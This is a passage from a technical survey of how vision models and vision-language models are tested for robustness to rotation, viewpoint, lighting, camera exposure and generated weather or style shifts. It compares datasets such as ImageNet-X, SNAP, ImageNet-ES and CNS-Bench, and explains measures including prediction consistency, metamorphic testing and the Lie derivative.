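Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether training on variation in some categories helps with others. During training, they varied one factor in 27 categories and showed the other 27 only in the usual setting. When the factor changed for the unvaried categories, the average gap was 50 points, compared with 20 points when no category had varied in training. For light colour, the gap grew from 3.2 points to 49.7.

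Varying the factor in only some categories was therefore worse than not varying it at all, probably because the factor had become a clue to the label. If unusual light appeared only on the 27 varied categories, a model could use it to rule out the other 27.

Only categories very similar to a varied category avoided much of this damage. However, the team measured similarity by the meanings of category names, so it may have missed objects that look alike but have unrelated names.

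Robustness to one factor carried over weakly to others. When half of the training objects varied in a single factor, the gaps for the other factors shrank by 1–3 points on average. The transfer was strongest between position and light colour. The gap for pose shrank least, so a developer can't expect shifted and recoloured images to prepare a model for views from behind. Training with all the factors varying together reduced the pose gap much more.

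### ConvNeXt and Swin in a simulated kitchen

*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) compares ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with Swin, a vision transformer. It pairs each ConvNeXt with a Swin of nearly the same size and ImageNet accuracy. The team rendered 272,000 images of 92 objects in a simulated kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting, changing the object's pose, size or occlusion, or the viewpoint.

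Networks trained on photographs may fail on rendered objects for reasons unrelated to viewpoint. The team therefore started from the images that a network had classified correctly in an easy reference condition:

conserved share = (these images still correct after the change) / (images correct in the reference condition)

If a network recognises 800 of 1,000 objects from an elevation of 45 degrees and still recognises 584 of those 800 from directly above, its conserved share is 73%. The best network, a large ConvNeXt, achieved about this share. Unlike the robustness score, the conserved share does not include wrong answers that become right. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses, so the share for single guesses would probably be lower.

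ConvNeXt retained more correct answers than Swin in views from above at every network size. It also did better on small objects at several network sizes, while Swin was slightly ahead under heavy occlusion. The choice between them therefore depends on which nuisance variable matters most. Larger networks and more varied training data helped both designs.

Lighting may explain part of ConvNeXt's advantage. Its lead was larger when the camera circled the object than when the object turned in front of a fixed camera. The circling camera sometimes faced a bright window, so this test changed the lighting as well as the viewpoint.

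ConvNeXt also kept much of its accuracy when half of the image patches were missing, which is further evidence that a network does not need attention to handle missing patches.

The effect of changing the viewpoint also depends on the object. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), the vision model DINOv3 generally did best, but it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands when the viewpoint changed most. Both objects are thin, so a new angle can change most of their outline.

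### Position and size in vision-language models

*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang et al., 2025) tested 21 VLMs on basic tasks while varying position, size, orientation and surroundings. The models had to name an object from 90 categories or pick an arrow's direction from eight options. When position varied, GPT-4o did best, correctly identifying 31.5% of objects and 78.2% of arrow directions. Most of the other models named fewer than 10% of the objects correctly.

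Such low accuracy makes robustness hard to measure. The team's own robustness measure gives higher scores for consistent answers, so a consistently wrong model can do well. Phi-3-Vision scored 100 out of 100 for objects at different orientations but named only 1.8% of them correctly, compared with 1.1% expected from guessing.

Several models read arrows better near the edges of the image than in the middle. Llama 3.2 11B, for example, was right 35.9% of the time near the edges and 27.2% in the middle. The evidence from objects is weaker, since LLaVA-1.6 scored 1.95% near the edges and 1.94% in the middle.

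LLaVA's accuracy also fell as objects shrank, then levelled off when they covered about a hundredth of the image's area, or a tenth of its width and height. Fan and colleagues compare this to the limit of human eyesight, but accuracy may have levelled off only because it was already as low as it could go.

They blame the design of the models more than the training data, because training on more varied images helped only a little. This conclusion is too strong, since they also say they probably used too little extra data.

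Newer models handle changes in size well when the shapes are familiar. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) had six VLMs compare a character with a copy at 10–90% of its size, or with a different character. All six were right at least 98.7% of the time on printed English letters. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, GPT-5.2 scored 98.8% when the sizes were equal but 79.7% when one was shrunk.

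### Ignoring a rotation and reporting it

Turning a photograph of a mug upside down should change a model's answer to "Which way up is this picture?" but not its answer to "What is this?" As with the direction of light, a model whose features are fully invariant to rotation could only guess which way up the picture is. A model's failure to report a rotation is therefore not evidence that the rotation disturbs its other answers.

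Rotation studies of frontier models have mostly tested whether the models can report the rotation. These studies cover o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, but not newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose from four options how far a photograph had been turned counter-clockwise. These are the scores on 50 photographs.

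| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

GPT-5's two scores for sideways pictures average 50%. A model that always detected that a picture was sideways but chose the direction at random would get the same average. GPT-4o's errors fit this pattern, since it mainly confused the two sideways orientations.

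Niu and colleagues used a simple procedure to raise GPT-4o's accuracy on pictures turned by 270 degrees from 21% to 86%. They gave it each photograph in four versions, turned by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, then subtracted the added turn from each answer and took the most common result. One of the four versions is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o usually recognised both orientations.

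Qiu and colleagues asked models whether the second picture in a pair was a rotated copy of the first. Half of the pairs contained such a copy, and the table gives the share of these copies that each model recognised.

| | Photographs | Sketches | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.3% | 14.5% | 13.6% |
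| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

The characters were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees and the pictures by 90, 180 or 270, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to nearly every pair, which gave it an overall accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing.

Every model named the main object in at least 94% of the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. This is only weak evidence that rotation did not affect the models, because the upright picture appeared next to the rotated one. The rotated charts in the study by Oamen and colleagues are a more direct test, and GPT-5.2's score fell by 21 points on them.

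Even GPT-5.2, which scored 99% on photographs, may not have worked out the rotation. The non-matching pairs showed two different pictures, so a model could often answer correctly by checking whether both showed the same dog. Mirror images would be a stricter control, because they show the same dog but no rotation can produce them.

Some of the failures seem to come from how models interpret the question. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised 85.1% of rotated Malayalam letters, up from 34.0% without them, while its correct rejections fell only from 93.6% to 91.5%. The same examples made Qwen2.5-VL-32B answer "yes" more often to both matching and non-matching pairs. Its recognition of copies rose from 6.4% to 51.1%, but its correct rejections fell from 97.9% to 66.0%.

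### Predicting what a rotation would show

In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict how a string will read upside down without seeing it rotated. They used strings that remain readable after the rotation, such as "n6", which becomes "9u". MiniCPM-V-4.5 predicted best of the nine open models tested. It read 95.3% of the original strings and 96.5% of the rotated ones, but it predicted only 6.1% of the rotated readings from the original image.

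Rotated strings such as "9u" are ordinary upright text, so reading them did not test robustness to upside-down text. The models also did poorly at prediction when given the strings as typed text, so much of the difficulty is not visual. The team tested only small models, so these results are a poor guide to what frontier models can do.

### Changes of viewpoint

VLMs also struggle to report viewpoint. In *Lost in Space?* (2026), models had to work out how the camera had moved between two views of a room. SIFT, a much older method that matches small details between images, scored 0.89 on one set of rooms and 0.64 on a harder set. It beat the best VLMs on both, and the VLMs often did worse than guessing. When the camera moved further, SIFT became less accurate because fewer details matched, whereas people did better.

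*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether a change in viewpoint affects how well models estimate a task's progress by comparing an image with a demonstration. Most models, especially small and medium-sized ones, did substantially worse when the image and demonstration came from different viewpoints. Prompting strong models such as GPT-5 to reason about progress step by step improved these results only modestly, and often made their estimates worse when the viewpoint was the same.

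## Photographing, rendering or generating images with one factor changed

Measuring how a camera setting or a new viewpoint affects a model requires images in which only that condition changes. Corruptions meet this requirement exactly, but they can only alter an existing image. Researchers have four other sources of images, each with its own side effects.

| Source of images | What the tester controls | What leaks in | What is hard to vary |
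|---|---|---|---|
| Existing photographs | Which photographs count as examples of a condition | Image quality, background and type of object often change too | Anything people rarely photograph |
| New photographs in a studio | Lamps, camera settings and positions | The set-up itself affects every picture | Weather, large objects, hundreds of categories |
| Rendered scenes | Every object, lamp and camera | All the images look somewhat artificial | Snow, and objects without a 3D model |
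| Generated images | A text description and its strength | Whatever the generator associates with the description | Exact amounts, such as a lamp's brightness |

### Labelling existing photographs

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) labels all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and 12,000 training photographs, with the ways each is unusual. A trained annotator compared each photograph with three typical examples of its category and ticked which of sixteen factors made it different, such as pose, background, an object blocking the view or darker lighting. The typical examples were the photographs that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the most confidence, so they were easy for a classifier but not necessarily taken under standard conditions.

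The team compared models using an error ratio:

error ratio = (error rate on photographs with the factor) / (error rate on all photographs)

If a model mislabels 20% of all photographs and 40% of those with a blocked object, its error ratio for blocked objects is 2. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for unusual textures, blocked objects and unusual subtypes, such as a minivan among cars, so it mislabelled about a third of those photographs. Tests of 2,200 models found much the same weaknesses regardless of design or training.

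Pose was among the least harmful factors in the annotated photographs but the most harmful in the rendered images of Ibrahim and colleagues. The two studies probably measured different things. Annotators ticked "pose" for 39,862 of the 50,000 photographs because the label also covered objects that differed only in their position in the frame. Most of these photographs show ordinary views like those in the models' training data.

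To stop such common factors from dominating, the team kept only one main factor per photograph, the one closest in meaning to the annotator's written explanation. This left some very small groups, including 80 photographs with a blocking object and 45 with brighter lighting. If brightness made no difference, a model with a 20% error rate would make about 9 mistakes on those 45 photographs. Chance could easily change that to 6 or 12, giving an error ratio of 0.67 or 1.33. None of the sixteen factors is the colour of the light.

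The ratios also depend on one another, because their average, weighted by group size, is always 1 if every photograph belongs to exactly one group. When training lowers the ratio for one factor, the ratio for some other factor has to rise, even if the model makes no more mistakes there. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that colour jitter made networks more robust to unusual colours and darkness but more sensitive to pose. Some of the apparent increase in sensitivity to pose may come from how the ratios are calculated.

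Existing photographs also mix factors. For example, an object that fills the frame is more likely to be cut off at the edge, and unusual colours often come with unusual patterns. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be labelling errors, because ImageNet's labels were least accurate for the same factors that gave the best models trouble.

Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid mixing factors when they built OOD-CV. They searched the web for combinations such as "car+hotdog" and discarded pictures that were unusual in more than one way. This left 2,632 new photographs. After they added suitable pictures from existing collections, they had about 52 for each factor and category. Labelling took more than 650 hours. They dropped bottles and televisions because they couldn't find enough unusual examples.

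On these photographs, a training method called AugMix, which blends each image with heavily altered copies of itself, helped with some factors but not others. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy in unusual weather from 69.2% to 75.2% and on unusual textures from 76.2% to 82.1%. Accuracy on unusual poses barely changed, from 73.8% to 73.3%, possibly because editing an image can't show the other side of an object.

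Combining unusual factors lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. An unusual pose lowered it by 11.4 points and an unusual background by 6.5, but the two together lowered it by 24.5. Photographs that are unusual in both pose and background may also be unusual in ways that nobody labelled, so the extra loss can't be attributed entirely to the combination.

### Exposure and camera settings

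Three settings control how bright a photograph is. The shutter speed determines how long the sensor collects light, the aperture how wide the lens opens, and the ISO how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. Photographers count changes in stops, and each stop doubles or halves the exposure. One formula combines all three settings into an exposure value (EV):

EV = log₂(*N*² / *t*) − log₂(ISO / 100)

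Here *t* is the exposure time in seconds and *N* is the f-number, which rises as the lens opening gets smaller. A higher EV gives a darker photograph of the same scene. With an exposure time of 1/30 of a second, f/8 at ISO 100 and f/16 at ISO 400 both give an EV of about 10.9. The two photographs are equally bright, but the one at ISO 400 has more noise, and its smaller lens opening keeps more of the scene in focus.

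For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) arranged 100 scenes on a table in a blacked-out room, each with two to five objects of one kind, such as water bottles or keyboards. They photographed each scene from a tripod with every combination of 18 shutter speeds, 5 apertures and 7 ISO values. Two LED panels lit the table at either 1,000 lux, like an overcast day, or 10 lux, like twilight. The team kept 37,558 photographs after discarding those that were almost entirely black or white.

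This design isolates exposure well but leaves out other conditions. The team set the white balance by hand and fixed it for each light level, so the study did not test changes in the colour of the light. Nothing in the scenes moved, so slow shutter speeds never caused the motion blur they would with a passing car. The objects stood in ordinary poses on a plain grey cloth, and all the photographs came from one model of camera.

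Kotseruba and Tsotsos also checked which exposures are common in training data by looking for camera settings in the metadata of 13 common datasets, which list 1.3 billion images in total. Of the photographs with this information, 72% used automatic exposure and 26% manual settings, and most came from well-lit places. The datasets therefore probably contain few badly exposed photographs. However, this evidence is limited because only 44.7 million images, or 3.3%, had all three settings recorded. Datasets built from Flickr and Wikipedia kept far more metadata than general web collections, and their photographers may be more careful than most.

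The team tested 52 models: 23 image classifiers, 16 object detectors and 13 VLMs. Classifiers did best on photographs within about two stops of the camera's automatic exposure, where eight of the top ten matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy. Underexposure hurt classifiers more than overexposure, while the opposite was true for detectors. Large classifiers trained on many images lost the least accuracy. A ConvNeXt trained on two billion captioned images scored over 70% even with a thirty-second of the best exposure, or with 256 times as much.

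Low scores were due partly to exposure and partly to the age of ImageNet's photographs. Most date from before 2009, and the dataset's phones are mainly flip phones and models with keyboards. Classifiers often mistook the modern phones in the test for iPods, and even the large ConvNeXt identified only 53% of phones correctly.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also measured whether models gave consistent answers to nearly identical photographs of the same scene taken with different camera settings. They counted a model as sensitive to a group of such photographs if the standard deviation of its scores was larger than their mean. Even the five best classifiers were sensitive to nearly 10% of the groups.

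That figure probably understates the inconsistency. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, a model that is right on a share *p* of the group has scores with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is larger than *p* only when *p* is below one half. A model that recognised the water bottles in 60% of near-identical photographs would therefore not count as sensitive.

To compare the VLMs with people, the team showed 43 volunteers 8,600 of the photographs, each for a fifth of a second. The volunteers and the VLMs had to name or count the objects. People averaged 66% and the best VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 77%. At the best exposure, though, people reached 89% and the three best VLMs reached 77–80%.

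People's low average came mainly from the darkest photographs, which looked almost black on the monitor and left people guessing. A model receives the pixel values directly and can use differences between dark pixels that a person wouldn't see at a glance. The comparison on dark images therefore reflects the monitor and the short viewing time as much as vision. On overexposed photographs, people beat nearly all the VLMs. The VLMs were small models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

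### Photographing screens and prints

Collecting hundreds of kinds of object in a studio is impractical, so some researchers photograph pictures of objects instead. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the dataset ImageNet-ES this way in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the ceiling lamps on and off, using automatic exposure and either 27 or 64 manual settings. This gave them 202,000 images whose correct labels they already knew. Training a model on such photographs as well as on digitally altered images made it more robust to both ImageNet-ES and the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

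A screen produces its own light, so switching on a lamp changes the look of a mug on a screen much less than that of a real mug. A follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, therefore uses prints, which *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes as a more realistic test of ambient light. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 prints under six light settings, producing 192,000 images. But a print is flat and its shadows and highlights are part of the ink, so moving a lamp to one side brightens that side of the paper without moving the shadow on the printed mug.

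They used the dataset to test a method called Lens, which photographs a scene with several camera settings and keeps the picture on which the model is most confident:

chosen setting = the setting *s* for which max over labels *c* of *P*(*c* | *x*ₛ) is highest

Here *x*ₛ is the photograph taken with setting *s*. If a classifier labels one photograph "dog" with 55% confidence and a brighter one "dog" with 80% confidence, Lens keeps the brighter one. It also keeps a photograph in which the classifier mislabels the dog as "bear" with 90% confidence. Baek and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 47.58% over other methods, including the camera's automatic exposure.

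Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tested whether this advantage depended on how the prints were made and photographed. They randomly chose 20 of the 1,000 pictures and printed each at two sizes. Most of the small prints were about 2 centimetres wide, and the large ones were 13 centimetres wide. They photographed both sizes in wide and zoomed-in views, under five light levels. The table gives the average accuracy of twelve models, and its last row comes from the published images of the same 20 pictures.

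| Prints and framing | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best setting in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
| Published benchmark | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |

Changing only the print size and framing raised accuracy under automatic exposure from 54% to 88%. A developer who saw only the lower figure could easily blame the light or the camera settings for a loss caused by a tiny print.

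Lens beat automatic exposure by more than 20 points for all twelve models on the published images. In the new photographs, automatic exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points on average, which is too little to separate the two methods with only 20 pictures. Lens still helped some of the weaker networks. For example, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 20% to 33% on small prints in the wide view.

The automatic exposures in the published set seem to have been unusually poor. Yuan and colleagues describe them as noticeably darker and blurrier than their own. On the published images, using a single manual setting for every picture, chosen in hindsight, scored 51.5%, slightly better than Lens. Most of the published gain therefore didn't require adapting to each scene. In the new photographs, automatic exposure did about as well as the best fixed setting.

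Nobody has established why the published exposures were so dark. The camera may have measured the brightness of the whole page, including the white paper, and underexposed the small picture in the middle. But the small prints in the new study also had wide white margins, and automatic exposure worked reasonably well on them. Print quality, lighting, camera model and lens could also have contributed. Yuan and colleagues had no access to the uncropped originals and didn't test these explanations separately.

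They also photographed four physical scale models under three kinds of lighting: a dog, two cars and a frog. Automatic exposure averaged 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. Each vision model was tested on only 12 combinations of object and light, so the gap is little more than one combination per vision model. This result fits those from the prints but adds little evidence.

Choosing the best camera settings in hindsight gave 97.9% accuracy on the real objects, which suggests that better camera control could still help a great deal. This figure is too optimistic as a target, because it counts a model as correct if any of 288 settings produced the right answer, and some of those answers were probably right by chance.

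### Rendered scenes

Rendering software gives the tester control over every object, light and camera, so two images can differ in only one variable. For *PUG* (2023), researchers used the video game software Unreal Engine to build four datasets for testing and training vision models. They said such data would be ideal "if only it was closer to real data".

The gap matters because a model may fail on a rendered chair only because it looks rendered. Leinberger's (2026) master's thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, used a newer version of the same engine to vary viewpoint, material, light, background and fog. Accuracy was significantly lower on rendered images than on real photographs. ResNet-50 had the largest drop. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained on unlabeled images, did much better but still failed on views from directly above.

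The thesis is also one of the few tests in this area with coloured light. Leinberger lit the objects with red, blue, green, yellow or dim light. Accuracy was consistently highest under the dim light, which suggests that the coloured light reduced accuracy more than low light did. This ranking could change with a stronger tint or a darker scene.

A tester can reduce the effect of the artificial look by comparing rendered images only with each other, as Ruiz and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues did. Some of the effect may remain, because a network that only just recognises a rendered chair could fail to recognise it after a small rotation that would not cause an error in a photograph.

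Rendered images seem more reliable for ranking models than for predicting their accuracy. Leinberger found that the models ranked similarly on the rendered images and on established sets of unusual photographs and drawings. The rankings agreed less for datasets closer to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

### Generated images and sliders

Rendering needs a 3D model of every object, and effects such as snow are hard to simulate. A diffusion model can produce both the objects and the effects from a text description. It creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. But if a tester changes the description from "a picture of a fox" to "a picture of a fox in heavy snow", the fox's posture and position may also change, even when the starting noise is the same.

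Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, solved much of this problem with sliders. A slider is a small set of extra weights that pushes the image from "fox" towards "fox in heavy snow":

weights used = original weights + *s* × slider weights

The strength *s* runs from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 2.5. The early steps of generation determine the layout, so the team applied the slider only during the last 75% of steps. This mostly keeps the fox in place as snow builds up around it.

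The team trained a separate slider for each combination of 100 ImageNet categories and 14 shifts. Eight of the shifts are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The other six are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms. None of the shifts changes the viewpoint or the camera settings, and none changes only the colour of the light.

A strong slider can change an object, such as a saxophone, so much that nobody would recognise it. The team used a filter with four checks to remove such images. Two measure how well the image fits a description of its category, with and without the shift, and two compare its features with those of the unshifted image. The filter rejects an image that fails at least two checks. On images that people had labelled, it removed 88% of those that no longer showed their category and wrongly removed 12% of the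 good ones. A simpler filter removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones, so it would have discarded many images that were merely difficult. In a random sample of 300 images from the final benchmark, people found three that no longer showed their category.

The labelled images covered only snow and cartoon style, so the filter's error rates for the other twelve shifts are unknown. The filter may also favour certain models. It uses CLIP and DINOv2 to check images, so it tends to keep those that these two models still link to the right category or the original picture. Both models were also tested, and versions of them had some of the best robustness scores.

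The final benchmark contains 192,168 of the 420,000 generated images. Dünkel and colleagues used it to test more than 40 classifiers. The table gives the average accuracy of five of these classifiers over all 14 shifts.

| Classifier | *s* = 0 | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 87% | 82% | 69% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 89% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 88% | 79% |
| VMamba-B | 91% | 89% | 80% |
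| DINOv2-L | 92% | 91% | 86% |

ViT-B and DeiT3-B have nearly the same design but were trained differently, and DeiT3-B scored ten points higher at full strength. VMamba is a state-space model, which processes image patches in sequence instead of comparing them all with one another. The team concluded that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks, but VMamba led DeiT3-B by only about a point, which is too little to support a general claim about the design.

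Averages can also hide changes in the ranking. With the painting style, ViT-B lost less accuracy than the other designs at low strength and more at high strength, whereas the order stayed the same at every strength with the cartoon style. A benchmark with only one strength would therefore have given a misleading ranking for paintings. The team treated two models as tied if their one-standard-error ranges overlapped, which is a lenient test, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be due to chance.

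Sliders also make it possible to ask when a model first fails on a particular image. Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point as the smallest strength at which the classifier *f* gives the image *x*ₛ a label other than the correct one, *c*:

failure point = min { *s* : *f*(*x*ₛ) ≠ *c* }

Suppose a classifier recognises the fox at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1, calls it a wolf at 1.5, recognises it again at 2 and fails at 2.5. Its failure point is 1.5, but the true value could be anywhere above 1 and up to 1.5, because the benchmark has images only at steps of 0.5. The failure point also does not reflect the recovery at 2, so it is best read together with the accuracy at each strength.

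For snow, the number of failure points rose gradually with strength, while for the cartoon style most occurred at a strength of around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start to answer "comic book" at that point. "Comic book" is an ImageNet category, and arguably not a wrong answer for a cartoon of a fox.

The strength of a slider has no physical unit, so a setting of 2 doesn't correspond to a particular depth of snow or visibility in fog. The same setting may also mean different things for a fox and a canoe, since each has its own slider. In a user study, people could clearly identify the intended shift in only 24% of images at strength 1 and 84% at 2.5. Small drops in performance at low strength may therefore be due to how little the image changed rather than to the classifier's robustness.

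Weather is the only condition for which researchers have directly compared generated images with photographs. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs and tested it on both kinds of image. It scored 68.4% on 500 photographs of unusual weather. On generated snow, rain and fog, it stayed at about 95% up to strength 1.5 and was still above 68.4% at strength 3.

The team attributes this gap to other problems in the photographs, such as poor image quality and objects that are partly hidden or cut off. This is plausible, since some of the photographs visibly have these problems. But generated weather may also be milder than the weather people choose to photograph, and generated objects may be more typical of their category. The comparison is especially weak for fog, because only 24 of the 500 photographs were assigned to it. Photographs of the same car on a clear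 day and a foggy one would help separate these explanations.

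## Measuring invariance in outputs and internal features

Most studies compare the model's outputs on two images that differ in only one condition. Others compare the network's internal features, or try to prove that no setting of that condition within a given range changes the output.

### Measures based on answers

The simplest measures compare a model's accuracy before and after a change. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two accuracies, and the robustness score is their ratio. Both can hide changed answers, as in the test by Sui and colleagues, because answers that become wrong can be offset by others that become right.

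| Without tint | With tint | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

The classifier is right on 80 of 100 images both with and without the tint. The accuracy drop is therefore zero and the robustness score is 1, although the tint changes 40 of the predictions.

Two other measures detect the instability. Prediction consistency, the share of images that get the same answer before and after the change, is 60% here. Worst-case accuracy, which counts an image only if the model is right at every setting in a range, is also 60%. The two measures differ when a model gives the same wrong answer twice, because that answer counts toward consistency but not toward accuracy.

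Measuring consistency requires a baseline, because answers can change for reasons other than the tint. Cidon and colleagues' classifier gave different labels to two photographs taken a second apart, and many VLMs generate their words partly at random. If 15 of the 100 answers also change between two untinted photographs, the tint probably didn't cause all 40 changes.

Worst-case accuracy can be far below average accuracy. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) tested an ordinary classifier that scored 74.4% on unaltered ImageNet photographs. When the researchers searched for a brightness shift of up to 40% in either direction that would make the classifier mislabel each photograph, its accuracy fell to 18.4%. The test was harsher than real lighting because it didn't cap pixel values, so some could become brighter than pure white. Worst-case accuracy also depends on how many settings a tester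 tries, since adding a setting can lower it but never raise it.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks whether a model's answers to related images are consistent with each other. The tester runs the model on an image and an altered copy, then checks whether the two answers satisfy a rule called a metamorphic relation. The images don't need labels. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Chen and recommends it for software whose correct output is unknown or too expensive to obtain.

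Some relations require the output to stay the same when the image changes. For example, *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) tests whether programs that locate a person's joints find them in the same places after a photograph is converted to greyscale. Other relations require the output to change in a predictable way, which is called equivariance. If a program finds a mug between columns 100 and 160 of an image 640 pixels wide, it should find the mug between columns 480 and 540 after the image is flipped horizontally.

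If a model's two answers violate the expected relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Answers that satisfy the relation are weaker evidence that the model is right, because it may have called a mug a bowl both times.

If the relation itself is wrong, correct answers count as failures. This can happen in VLM-RobustBench when flipping an image changes the correct answer. In a flipped photograph, a person's left wrist looks like a right wrist, so a perfect program would fail on every picture if the relation mirrored each joint's position but kept its name.

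Relations can also be too strict. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) covers cars that share sensor data. Requiring exactly equal results there produced many false failures because detected positions drift slightly. The method also discards an edited scene if no car can detect the edited object on its own. This removes unrealistic scenes, but it could also remove scenes in which every car misses a clearly visible vehicle.

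Testers can search for harmful changes instead of choosing them at random. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) looks for the smallest set of image changes that breaks a relation. The search exposed more failures than random testing in CLIP and BLIP, two older models that link images with text. Because the search targets harmful changes, its failure rate overstates how often a robot would fail in ordinary use.

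### Testing against a written requirement

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) combines metamorphic testing with image editing. It starts from written requirements, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car must not accelerate". The vehicle's colour is irrelevant here, so changing it should not make the car accelerate.

For each requirement, the team took 100 images on which the model behaved correctly. An image generator edited one feature, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, ten times per image. A VLM compared each edit that made the model fail with its original and described what had changed. The most common descriptions became the features to test in the next round. This revealed that teal vehicles caused failures, although the team had not chosen teal as a feature to test.

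One of the models, a driving network trained in a simulator, broke the rule about the vehicle ahead in 39.7% of tests with a green vehicle, 11.3% with a blue one and 10.5% with a truck. It failed far more often when the whole background changed. In 90.3% of those tests, it broke a second rule, which forbids steering left from the leftmost lane outside an intersection.

Some of these failures may come from the editing, since edited scenes can look unlike the simulator images the network was trained on. This is unlikely to explain the gap between green and blue vehicles, because the same tool produced both colors, but it could explain much of the background result. Repainting a scene with the same kind of background would help to separate the effect of editing from the effect of changing the background.

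The team used automatic checks to confirm that the edited images still met the condition in the requirement, and 93.4% did. Of all reported tests, 16.3% exposed a failure. This average overestimates the failure rate for features in general, because the team left out most of the combinations that had shown no failures in the first round.

People still have to decide which features are irrelevant. Mozumder and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. If an edit turns the bus into an ordinary car, the rule no longer applies, so driving past is not a failure.

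### Similarity of features

Researchers can also measure how much a network's features change. A common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of features, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The cosine similarity between two lists of feature values is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. High similarity doesn't guarantee the same label. Suppose a classifier outputs "mug" when the first value is larger and "bowl" when the second is. A tint that changes the features from (4, 3) to (3, 4) changes the label, even though the similarity is 0.96. The label can also stay the same when similarity is low. If the classifier doesn't use a third value, a change from (4, 3, 0) to (4, 3, 12) lowers the similarity to 0.38 without affecting the label.

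Qiu and colleagues measured the similarity between characters and their rotated copies in four image encoders, the networks that turn images into features. Similarity generally fell as the angle increased, most steeply in DINOv2. It stayed relatively high in the encoder from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yet the complete VLM recognised only about 2% of the copies as rotated versions. The features may contain too little information about orientation, or the rest of the model may fail to use that information.

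### The Lie derivative

Similarity depends on how far the tester rotates or shifts the image. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoided this choice by measuring how fast the output starts to change. For an output that should stay the same, the Lie derivative is

lim (*t* → 0) of [*f*(*T*ₜ*x*) − *f*(*x*)] / *t*

Here *T*ₜ shifts or rotates the image *x* by an amount *t*. If shifting a photograph by 0.01 pixels lowers the score for "mug" from 0.800 to 0.798, the derivative is about −0.2 per pixel. For features that should move with the image, the method moves them back before subtracting the original features. The local equivariance error is the squared derivative divided by the number of outputs, averaged over many images.

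The error can be split into contributions from individual layers. Each contribution combines the error that arises in a layer with how much later layers amplify or reduce it. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and the nonlinear steps between layers, while the largest source in vision transformers was cutting the image into patches.

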